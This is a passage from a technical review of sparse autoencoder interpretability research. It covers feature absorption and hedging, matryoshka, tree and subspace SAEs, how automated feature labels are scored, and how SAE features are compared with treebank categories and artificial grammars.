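To look for hedging in real models, they trained an SAE, added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature had mixed in a property that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift away from that property. They measured how much the old directions had changed along the new ones, and subtracted the change along random directions. They also gave a copy of the SAE the same extra training without the new features, to show how much the directions would have changed anyway.

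In one case, an added feature fired on CSS style sheets in HTML code. The old feature that changed most along the added feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was far higher at 4,096 features and below than in larger dictionaries, but it never reached zero. The vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so even a dictionary with nearly twice as many features had a lot of hedging. A small dictionary chosen to avoid absorption would therefore have broad features that are less pure than they look.

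### Matryoshka SAEs and seven Penn tags

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed a remedy for absorption in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It is trained to reconstruct the activation vector from, for example, the first 128 features alone, from the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary. General features tend to end up in the smallest dictionary. If a determiner feature in that dictionary failed to fire on "the", and the feature for "the" were outside it, the first 128 features would reconstruct the activation vector for "the" badly.

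But the smallest dictionary is also where hedging is worst. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level *m* its own weight β in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *Sₘ* is their sparsity penalty. The full loss also has a term that keeps features from going unused. Hedging adds some of the specific property to the encoder of the general feature, while absorption subtracts some. With the right weight, these effects can cancel out. In a toy example with one general property and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect features.

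Balancing the weights worked less well when the specific properties had different frequencies. Chanin and colleagues let them occur in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the general property was present, and no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, the general feature had slightly too much of the most frequent property and slightly too little of the rarest. Determiners also differ in frequency, with "the" much more common than "every" or "each", so balancing the weights might leave a determiner feature that is too strong on "the" and too weak on rare determiners.

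They next trained matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features and an average of 40 active per token. Each level's weight was the next larger level's weight times a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, the largest level had a weight of 1 and the smallest about 0.32. A multiplier of 0 gave an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gave a standard matryoshka SAE. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier.

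Their tests included a direct comparison with grammar. Chanin and colleagues regarded parts of speech as a good test because they are very general and should therefore appear in the smallest dictionary. They chose seven tags from the Penn Treebank:

| Penn tag | Words it covers | Open or closed class |
|---|---|---|
| TO | "to" | Closed, one word |
| IN | Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions | Closed |
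| DT | Determiners | Closed |
| CC | Coordinating conjunctions | Closed |
| NNS | Plural common nouns | Open |
| PRP | Personal pronouns | Closed |
| POS | The possessive ending | Closed |

For each tag, they took the vector at the last token of every word and looked for the features that best separated words with the tag from all others. The main result uses only the best feature. They plotted the scores against the multiplier but didn't give exact values. In the general benchmark of single-feature probes, which covers other kinds of concept, a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard matryoshka SAE. They don't discuss whether this was also true of the tags, or which tags improved.

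The choice of tags also limits what we can conclude from the scores. Six of the seven are closed classes, and a feature for the word "to" would match TO perfectly. The best single feature for DT could be a feature for "the", as in the earlier example. Plural nouns are the best test of the seven because no feature for one word could cover many of them, but this tag is about inflection as much as word class. The experiment also keeps the full dictionary at 32,768 features, so it tests how training affects the match but not how dictionary size does.

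### Trees and groups of directions

A matryoshka SAE encourages general features but doesn't record which specific features belong to them. Researchers have usually matched the two after training, by checking whether the general feature (the parent) fires almost every time the specific feature (the child) does. Cao and colleagues show that this check isn't enough. In one dictionary, a feature for words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on the same tokens. Another feature had no recognisable meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it seemed to be the parent of many unrelated features.

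They therefore also train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and require the directions of both parent and child to be close to the probe's. By this standard, a feature that happened to fire on every "the" would not count as the child's parent unless it also helped to reconstruct the vector at those tokens.

Their Tree SAE builds such pairs into the dictionary. Each feature below the top level has a parent and can fire only if the parent does. If a feature for "the" had a determiner feature as its parent, the determiner feature would have to fire whenever the "the" feature did, which would rule out full absorption within the pair. As in a matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the vector without the lower ones. During training, the SAE moves inactive features to parents that need more children.

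Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with other types on the small model GPT-2, using about 24,000 features. Tree and matryoshka SAEs both had much less splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs' main advantage was that more of their parent and child pairs passed both conditions. At about 6,000 features they also had less splitting and absorption than matryoshka SAEs, but at 49,000 the two were about equal. Some pairs in the tree still failed the second condition, and Tree SAEs had more features that never fired. The researchers looked at example trees, such as one that divides company names into narrower groups, but didn't compare them with a treebank.

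*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) instead traces splitting to the fact that a standard SAE gives each feature one direction, while some properties may need several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, seem to lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions. If only one feature can fire at a time, an SAE needs many directions to approximate every point on the circle.

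Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the reconstruction may be off by at most 0.1. One direction is then good enough for points within about 5.7 degrees of its line, on either side of the centre if we allow negative strengths. It takes 16 directions to cover the whole circle, and 158 if the error may be only 0.01. If two features can fire together, two directions at right angles are enough for any point. For a property with *d* dimensions, a radius *t*, an error of at most ε and at most *k* active features, where *k* is smaller than *d*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions *N* satisfies

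$$N \ge C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* doesn't depend on the error. With one active feature, the exponent is *d* − 1, so the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

An SAE could avoid this by using *d* features at once, but they also prove that the L1 penalty discourages this. If a point lies halfway between two perpendicular directions, at a distance of 1 from the centre, rebuilding it from both directions gives a penalty of about 1.41. Using a new direction that points straight at it reduces the penalty to 1. The penalty fell by the same proportion in the case of "the", from 2 to 1.41. Here, though, a new direction can lower the penalty at any point between the old ones, so the SAE can keep reducing it by adding more and more narrow features.

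The proposed remedy, the subspace-aware SAE, replaces single directions with groups of directions. The limit on active units applies to whole groups, so a group counts once even when several of its directions are used. On GPT-2, one group of six directions fired on days, months, years and seasons. Earlier work had found 35 separate features for days, months and years in a standard SAE.

Subspace-aware SAEs also had less absorption on the first-letter task. In the fairest comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained all the SAEs on the same GPT-2 data, and the average absorption score was 0.046 for subspace-aware SAEs, 0.114 for TopK SAEs and 0.267 for basic ReLU SAEs. The difference was smaller on the larger model Mistral-7B, with 18.3% for subspace-aware SAEs and 24.0% for existing SAEs, but these SAEs also differed in training data and sparsity.

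Whether multi-dimensional features force grammatical categories to split depends on their geometry, which these experiments don't test. If all determiners share one direction *p*, as in the derivation above, a single feature can represent the class, so geometry doesn't force it to split. Absorption can still occur because it reduces the number of active features. If determiners occupy different points in a space of several dimensions, with no direction in common, a group of features might match the class, while position within that space distinguishes "the" from "this". In that case, it would be a mistake to compare treebank categories with the best single feature rather than with the group.

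### Following one category across dictionary sizes

None of the studies discussed here follows a treebank category across dictionary sizes. Bondielli and colleagues used one SAE for their 17 tags, and Brinkmann and colleagues studied inflection at one dictionary size. *Feature Hedging* varies the size when it measures hedging, but not when it tests the Penn tags. A determiner feature could plausibly be mixed in a small dictionary, clean in a medium one and full of gaps in a large one, but this prediction is untested.

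Such a study would have to keep the model, layer, type of SAE and training text the same. It would also need several SAEs of each size, since features can differ between training runs. The amount of training matters too, because larger dictionaries have more rare features, which need more text to develop.

Sparsity is harder to control. Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of 6,000, 24,000 and 49,000 features, with 8, 32 and 64 active features respectively. This is reasonable for comparing two types of SAE, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of size on a category, because absorption also depends on sparsity. If the number of active features is fixed, a larger dictionary will usually reconstruct the vectors more accurately, so sparsity and reconstruction error can't both stay the same. The best solution is probably to train SAEs at several levels of sparsity for each size and check whether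 size has the same effect at every level.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes also requires using the same treebank tags, the same token for each word and the same firing threshold. A larger dictionary has more candidate features, so its best one may score higher by luck. This makes it more important to choose features on one part of the corpus and score them on another.

An overall F1 score would still not distinguish splitting from absorption. That would require measuring the broadest feature's recall on each determiner separately, at every dictionary size. It would be good evidence of absorption if this feature's recall on "the" fell to zero while it kept firing on "every" and "each", and the direction of the feature for "the" gained a determiner component at the same time. If no feature in the larger dictionary fired on more than one or two determiners, the class would have split.

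## Whether automated explanations name words where a structure is at work

Few researchers compare SAE features with a treebank. Most have a second language model write a short label for each feature, because a dictionary of 100,000 features is too large to describe by hand. Many of these labels name words, such as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". Such a label is right if the feature is lexical, but the feature may instead respond to a structural category, and the label may name only a few common members of that category.

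### From strong activations to a label and a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text and record how strongly the feature fires at each token.
2. They pick a few passages in which it fires most strongly, sometimes add some with weaker activations, and mark the tokens on which it fires.
3. They give these passages to another language model, the explainer, and ask for a description of what the marked tokens have in common.
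4. They give the description to a judge, also a language model, which uses it to predict where the feature fires in new text.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, treat this method as standard. It also produced most of the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the several ways to score the fourth step. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. In detection scoring, the judge picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, some passages have marks on the right tokens and others on the wrong ones, and the judge has to tell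 the two kinds of passage apart.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested automated explanations of single neurons. GPT-4o mini described each of 100 neurons from the contexts that activated it most strongly, then classified 20 new examples per neuron, ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was inactive. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for neurons in a small ordinary model and 0.866 for neurons in a model trained to use few neurons at a time.

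In a generative test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

### When the feature really is lexical

Some labels name words because large dictionaries split categories into features for single words. But features for single words can also appear in a model that has learned no grammar. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled and scored 100 features per SAE. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar fuzzing scores, but the trained version of the smallest model scored higher than the random one. Scores fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token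 received a new random vector. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough to produce features with good explanation scores.

They measured how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens by calculating the entropy of its activation across tokens. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy was low in the random models, so a label that names a word is probably correct for most of their features. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, so later features respond to a wider range of words. Those features aren't necessarily grammatical, since a feature for words about ships would also have high entropy. The measure also uses only the strongest examples, so a determiner feature that fires most strongly on "the" would seem more specific to that word than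 it is.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAE training favours features tied to single tokens, because it treats the vector at each token as an independent example. The topic of a text usually stays the same for many tokens, while grammatical properties change from one word to the next. They therefore set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and added a loss term that rewards these features for having similar values at neighbouring tokens.

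Their argument is less relevant to lexical labels than it sounds, because they contrast local features with features for meaning. They count both "capitalized first word" and "plural noun" as local, although only the second is a grammatical category. A determiner feature has to switch off at the following noun, so the new loss term does not encourage an SAE to learn one.

Their results suggest that ordinary training preserves a lot of information about word classes. When they plotted tokens from exam questions by their features in a matryoshka SAE, the tokens clustered clearly by part of speech. Lexical features could produce some of this clustering, since they would place all occurrences of "the" close together, but they would not by themselves group different nouns. The choice of loss also affects how easy this information is to find. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with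 a random earlier token instead of its neighbour, the accuracy of five-feature probes for part of speech fell by 0.10.

Explanation scores hardly reflected such differences between dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE and two existing types all averaged 0.83. An average score is therefore little help in telling whether a dictionary contains features for words, word classes or topics.

### How an explainer could miss a category

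When the feature is structural, the error could enter at several points in the procedure.

The choice of passages is one of them. If 60% of determiners are "the", ten random examples would all contain "the" less than 1% of the time, so frequency alone is unlikely to mislead the explainer. But researchers usually pick the strongest examples. If the feature fires slightly more strongly on "the" than on other determiners, as in the earlier example of hedging, the ten strongest may well all contain "the". Cunningham and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. Their labels scored significantly lower on random fragments alone than when the strongest ones were mixed in, so the labels fitted strong activations better than the rest. But the experiment doesn't show whether they missed grammatical categories in particular.

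The score also depends on the examples where the feature does not fire. These often come from random text, where a particular word seldom appears in an unusual role. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case, a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, or about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so even a label that omits Los Angeles gets a perfect score. A feature that fires on determiners would have the opposite problem. Nearly every English passage contains a determiner, so passages where the feature does not fire would be hard to find. Detection scoring could then hardly test the feature's label, but fuzzing still could, because it compares individual tokens.

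In Zhang and Wang's own method, the judge ranks three passages with low, medium and high activation. They tested it on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium activations. The ranking method identified the correct description for all 80 features. A method that sorts activation strengths into fixed bins did so for 67, and methods that test only whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. So the choice of test can determine whether a wrong label passes, although they varied activation strength, not grammatical role.

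Scoring may also reward a list of common words more than the name of the category. Suppose a feature fires on every modal verb. One label is a list of the words "will", "can" and "would", and the other is "modal verbs". A judge has to decide for each of 20 marked tokens whether the feature fires. With the second label, it wrongly includes "have" and "need" in "have to" and "need to". The numbers are invented:

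| Marked tokens | Does the feature fire? | Ordinary test | Test with ambiguous words | Is the word list right? | Is "modal verbs" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "will", "can" or "would" as a modal | Yes | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| "must" | Yes | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| "have" or "need" before "to" | No | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Unrelated words | No | 8 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "will" or "can" as a noun | No | 0 | 6 | No | Yes |

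In the ordinary test, the word list gets 19 of 20 right and the correct label gets 18. Adding phrases such as "his will" and "a can" lowers the word list's score to 13, while the correct label still gets 18. Adding more modals, such as "might" and "should", would widen the gap. This example shows that the mechanism is possible, but none of the studies discussed here measured how often it affects real labels.

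Finally, marking a token doesn't show which of its properties the feature responds to. If "Socrates" is marked in a sentence, Zhang and Wang point out, the feature might respond to the word itself, to names, to the subject of the sentence or to the capital letter. This ambiguity could plausibly lead explainers to name words instead of structures, but that hasn't been tested. Explainers also receive the surrounding text, from which they can often infer a word's role.

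Automated explanations can give features grammatical labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* includes one for function words such as articles and prepositions, and another for inflectional endings in Bulgarian. But the paper lists the same 15 tokens from an example sentence for the function-word feature and for a feature whose label emphasises punctuation. Only three of the 15 are punctuation marks, so a grammatical label isn't necessarily accurate.

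### Errors in both directions

There are documented errors of both kinds. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found a label that named a word when the feature responded to an expression. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, and Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, mostly found the reverse:

| The feature fires on | The label names | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The expression "under someone's belt" | "belt" | Puri and colleagues |
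| "Hates" in film titles | Third-person singular present-tense verbs | He and colleagues |
| "can't", but not "won't" or "don't" | Negative contractions with "n't" | Han and colleagues |
| The word "terrestrial" and parts of it | Land-based habitats, animals or planets | Han and colleagues |

The "belt" case comes closest to this error, although the structure is a fixed expression, not a grammatical category. Puri and colleagues evaluate labels with four measures. Clarity is high if sentences written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if natural passages that fit the label activate it more than other passages do. Purity is high if strong activations occur only in passages that fit the label. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept in the label.

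The label "belt" scored high on responsiveness and purity because every passage with the expression contains the word. It scored low on clarity because sentences about ordinary belts didn't activate the feature. The wrong label therefore passed a test on natural text, and the error appeared only when the word was used in another way. This supports the suspicion that ordinary tests contain too few examples of the same word in different uses.

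In the "Hates" case, GPT-5 explained a feature from Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues tested the grammatical label with a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends", and the feature's activation stayed at zero. A list of invented film titles containing "Hates" raised it to 12.44. These results rule out a feature for third-person verbs in general, but they don't show that the word "Hates" is essential. The printed example includes no titles with "Loves" in place of "Hates", and no ordinary sentence with "she hates".

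Labels that are too broad may be common. Many of the Neuronpedia labels that Han and colleagues tested were apparently too broad or wrong. They tested ten features at each of four layers in each of three models. The labels' accuracy in predicting activations on new text ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. In the generative test, which depends on writing text that activates the feature, accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. When a language model tested and revised its own labels, generative accuracy rose to between 0.23 and 0.97.

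But we can't conclude from these numbers that lexical labels for structural features are rare, because a generative test easily misses that error. If a feature fires on all modal verbs and its label is "the word 'will'", sentences written from the label will activate the feature, so the label passes. The same problem could affect He and colleagues' training method, which rewards an explainer for the highest activation that its label produces in any test sentence. A label that names only the word that activates the feature most strongly can earn at least as much reward as a label for the whole category. Such training should reduce errors such as "third-person singular verbs", but it may also encourage labels that are too narrow.

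Purity is more useful for finding labels that are too narrow, since a feature labelled "will" would also fire strongly on "must" and "should". Puri and colleagues calculated purity for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose labels an earlier project had optimised for simulation scoring. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was lower. A good simulation score therefore doesn't guarantee that a label covers everything a neuron responds to. Puri and colleagues don't report how many of the missing cases were grammatical.

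### Labels based on a feature's effects or direction

A label could also describe what a feature does to the model's output. To produce such labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer either the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and least, or the tokens whose scores changed most when they turned the feature up. To test a label, they turned up the feature while the model wrote text, then asked a judge to use the label to pick out this text from three sets, two of which were produced with other features. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's layer outputs, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on strong activations, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two alternatives.

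The alternative labels were often more abstract, which might help reveal structures. However, the explainer still received lists of tokens, so it could wrongly label a list of nouns as a topic or a list of determiners as the word "the".

In an SAE with about 65,000 features on Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found two features that usually fired on different tokens but had similar effects on the model's prediction of one noun. One fired on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times. Their directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active, both usually made the noun "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score by an average of 0.56 and 0.61.

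Word-based labels would give a fairly good description of when these two features fire, but would leave out what the features have in common. Both "the" and "'s" can introduce a noun, although the Penn tags put them in separate classes. The shared effect might therefore be structural, but one target word isn't enough to show this. A better test would measure whether the features make nouns in general more likely.

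In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate feature labels without using examples of the features' activations. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model to describe it, using Neuronpedia labels for both training and scoring. In their main configuration, with Gemma 3 27B, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% to 80.5% of features, depending on the test set. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. If a Neuronpedia label wrongly named a word, a new label with the same mistake would count as a success.

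### A test for a single feature

Bondielli and colleagues recommend judging features against complete sets of linguistic categories and not just by their strongest examples. For a single feature, the most useful comparisons use the same word in different roles and different words in the same role. If its label is "the word 'drink'", there are at least four possibilities to separate:

| Test phrase | Feature for the word "drink" | Feature for verbs | Feature for "drink" as a verb | Feature for any word after "to" |
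|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to **drink**" | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "they **drink**" | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "the **drink**" | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "to **answer**" | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| "they **answer**" | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| "the **answer**" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The six phrases produce a different pattern for each possibility, whereas "to drink" alone activates all four features. The third possibility does occur, as when Yun and colleagues' factor for "left" came to respond mainly to the verb. In all six phrases, the preceding word shows the role, which is necessary because a left-to-right model cannot use later words.

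Han and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature for programming. It fired on "RLock", "mutex" and "synchronized" in code, which are different words with related functions, but not on "lock" in a sentence about a door. A label that named only the word "lock" would have missed "mutex" and "synchronized" and wrongly included the sentence about the door.

A grammatical version should use many ambiguous words in several sentences each, including words that were not in the explainer's examples. Researchers should record how strongly the feature fires, not only whether it does, because a weak response to "the drink" and a strong one to "to drink" would still be evidence that the feature is sensitive to grammatical role. If the feature fires on many verbs but stays at zero on a common one such as "drink", they should check for absorption before rejecting the structural label.

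## Dependency relations and phrases as features of single tokens

A feature has one value at each token, so to compare features with dependency relations or phrases, researchers first have to turn sentence structure into labels for single words. They can do this in several ways, and each defines a different feature to look for.

### From trees to token labels

Here are five ways to label "The keys to the cabinet are old":

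| Word | Relation to its head | Open slots | Phrases that start here | Phrases that end here | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | det | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| keys | nsubj | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| to | case | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| the | det | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| cabinet | nmod | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| are | cop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| old | root | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The relations follow Universal Dependencies, and the last three columns follow the Penn-style brackets. Open slots are the parts the sentence still needs after each word. After "The", it needs a noun and a predicate, and after "keys", it needs only a predicate. The preposition "to" then opens a second slot, which "cabinet" fills. Depth is the number of phrases that contain the word.

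A feature for subjects should fire on "keys" but not on "cabinet". A feature for a single open slot should fire on "keys", "cabinet" and "are". A feature for the ends of phrases should fire most strongly on "cabinet" and "old", where three phrases end. If a search for one of these features fails, the others may still exist. A word's depth also depends on the annotation scheme. "Are" is the shallowest word in the brackets, but in the UD tree it is one step below "old".

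Each of these labels leaves out information. The label "nsubj" doesn't identify the word that "keys" is the subject of, and marking "The" as the start of a phrase doesn't show where the phrase ends. The parser in *DPH Parser* (2026) stores nine kinds of information about each phrase, including its start, end, category and head. *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (2024) reduces the links between words to one label per word, but its system still combines the vectors of the two linked words to predict the type of relation.

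Dependency trees and phrase brackets also overlap only partly. As *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) points out, a word and everything below it in a dependency tree form a constituent. For example, "keys" and the words below it form the subject "The keys to the cabinet". But only three of the seven phrases in the example can be formed this way: the whole sentence, the subject and "to the cabinet". The verb phrase "are old" cannot, so a feature could match verb phrases in the brackets but nothing in the UD tree.

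### Labels that depend on later words

The annotator saw the whole sentence, but at each word a left-to-right model has processed only the sentence up to that point. Five of the seven words in the example come before their heads. At "keys", the sentence could still continue as "The keys, I left at home", where "keys" is an object. At "cabinet", the subject could continue with "in the hall", and then only one phrase would end at "cabinet" instead of three. A feature can therefore fairly be expected only to predict the analysis from the words so far.

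Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied such predictions with garden path sentences, which seem to have one structure until later words reveal another. "The guitarist knew the song" can end there, with "the song" as the object of "knew", or continue with "was too long", which makes "the song" the subject of a new clause. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and SAEs with 32,768 features, and estimated how much each feature affected the probabilities of the two continuations. They interpreted the most influential features by hand because they had found that language models described syntactic features poorly.

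Most of these features responded to a single word, but several in later layers matched structural labels. One fired on subjects of embedded clauses, and another on object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases. The second doesn't match any single UD relation, because its description covers both direct objects and modifiers such as "cabinet". A third feature fired at the ends of subordinate clauses, and also at some points where, given the words so far, the clause could have ended but didn't. Scoring against a treebank would count these extra firings as errors, although they are reasonable predictions.

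When a sentence was ambiguous, features for both readings were active. Suppose the last noun turns out to be a subject in 30 of 100 such sentences and an object in the other 70. A subject feature that fires weakly on all 100 would represent the uncertainty well, but its precision against the treebank would be only 0.30. A fairer test would compare the feature's activation with the share of continuations in which the noun becomes a subject.

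### Textbook constructions in LinguaLens

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, tested a much larger range of grammatical phenomena, from suffixes and passives to metaphor and politeness. They took 145 from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each, they compiled 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterfactual versions that remove it with as small a change as possible. Replacing "is eaten" with "eats", for example, removes a passive. They wrote the first five pairs by hand, then had language models produce the rest, which they corrected.

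They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE for each of its 32 layers. They kept the quarter of features whose average strength differed most between the two versions, and calculated two probabilities for each:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding the phenomenon switches the feature on, and the probability of necessity (PN) measures how often removing it switches the feature off. Suppose a feature is on in only the passive sentence of 36 pairs, both sentences of 5 pairs and neither sentence of 9 pairs. PS is then 36/45, or 0.80, and PN is 36/41, or 0.88. The final score is their harmonic mean, here 0.84. A feature counts as on if its strength reaches its median in the corpus. That median would be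 zero for a feature that is usually at zero, so Jing and colleagues presumably left out the zeros.

GPT-4o then judged whether each of the ten best features represented the phenomenon. Linguists agreed with it on 279 of 290 features. The selected features for syntax had the highest average scores, 0.82 in English and 0.86 in Chinese, compared with 0.75 and 0.64 for morphology. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jing and colleagues selected and scored the features on the same pairs.

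In a separate check, a feature for intransitive verbs fired in 74 of 80 sentences with such a verb, and in none of the 80 sentences for each of four other verb types, including transitive and linking verbs. When a left-to-right model processes a verb, its input doesn't yet include any object that follows, so the feature may depend on which verbs usually lack an object, or it may fire later in the sentence.

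The scores apply to whole sentences, so they don't show which word a feature fires on. "The mouse was chased by the cat" differs from its active version in the auxiliary, the form of the verb, the word "by" and the order of the nouns. A feature for any one of these differences could score well. UD labels single words, with "mouse" as a passive subject and "was" as a passive auxiliary. GPT-4o received the activations of individual tokens, but its judgment can't replace precision and recall measured on labelled words.

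The phenomena also differ from treebank relations. A few of the English ones, such as direct objects, clausal subjects and appositives, correspond to UD relations, but the list has no entry for ordinary subjects or noun phrases. These would be hard to add because nearly every English sentence has both, and no minimal change can remove them.

A feature could separate some of the pairs by responding to individual words alone. For the copula, one pair replaces "Summer is the best season" with "Summer ranks as the best season", so a feature for forms of "be" would separate them. Other pairs break the rule that the new sentence must be grammatical. One contrasts "stabilize the situation" with "stable the situation", so a feature could separate them by responding to the error.

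Jing and colleagues next looked for the layers in which these features are most active. They used 50 other English sentences and divided the model into four stages:

| Layers | Examples of the most prominent phenomena |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Past tense, plurals, linking verbs, passives |
| 3–8 | Relative clauses, cleft sentences, inversion |
| 9–16 | Questions, discourse markers, politeness |
| 17–31 | Metaphor, personification, commands |

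The stages overlap. For instance, features for metaphor also appear in layers 3 to 8. Features for syntax continue after layer 8, and their average peak strength in English rose from 0.12 at layer 0 to 2.59 at layer 30. Features for passives in the first three layers probably rely on local cues, such as "was" before a participle.

Finally, they changed features while the model wrote text, and GPT-4o compared each text with one the model had written without the change. They report results for five phenomena, of which only linking verbs are syntactic. When they set a linking-verb feature to 10, linking verbs became more prominent in 52% of cases, against 24% for random features. Setting it to zero made them less prominent in 48% of cases, against 40% for random features. If each rate comes from 50 texts, the second difference is only four texts and could be due to chance.

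The first effect is clearer but may be specific to one word. In one example, after the change, a description of an ideal room included the phrase "should be airy and bright and airy". More uses of "be" would satisfy the judge whether the feature represents linking verbs in general or only "be".

### Artificial languages with known grammars

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages with known grammars, because it is hard to know which structures a model should represent in natural text. The first language consists of matched brackets of two types, the second of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments, and the third of a fragment of English with six word classes of ten words each. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. The SAEs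 had between 128 and 1,024 features.

The arithmetic language has an exact version of the open slots in the table above, a counter that starts at 1. An operator with *n* arguments adds *n* − 1 to the counter, and a digit subtracts 1. In "add 3 negate 4", the counter is 2, 1, 1 and 0 after the four tokens. Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired when the counter was at 1, which in this example is on "3" and "negate". The feature's correlation with that description was 0.97. The left-context problem doesn't arise here, because the tokens so far always determine the counter.

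In the bracket language, one feature fired at a depth of 11 or more, with a correlation of 0.92. Another feature's strength at each opening bracket determined its strength at the matching closing bracket. This comes close to representing a relation between two tokens, but the feature's strengths fell into only a few ranges, so it must have had similar strengths for many pairs.

In the English fragment, features for verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions had correlations between 0.93 and nearly 1. Menon and colleagues don't give scores for nouns or pronouns.

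The results depended heavily on how they trained the SAEs. To measure this, they replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how many of the generated strings were still valid. Normalisation here means rescaling the vectors:

| SAE | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no normalisation | 49.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| TopK, input and reconstruction normalised | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
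| L1 penalty, no normalisation | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.3% |

These are averages over several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. SAEs with an L1 penalty also consistently failed to produce interpretable features. If a study finds no structural features, its training settings may be the reason.

The features that matched the grammar had almost no effect on the model's output. Menon and colleagues fixed the counter feature at its highest strength, at zero or at the negative of its highest strength. The four test sequences they print needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model always generated the right number. Changing the adjective feature had no visible effect on the mix of word classes in the output or the number of grammatical sentences.

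They therefore added a term to the training loss to encourage features that affect the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{caus}} = \lVert g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - (\lambda g(z_1) + (1-\lambda) g(z_2)) \rVert_2^2$$

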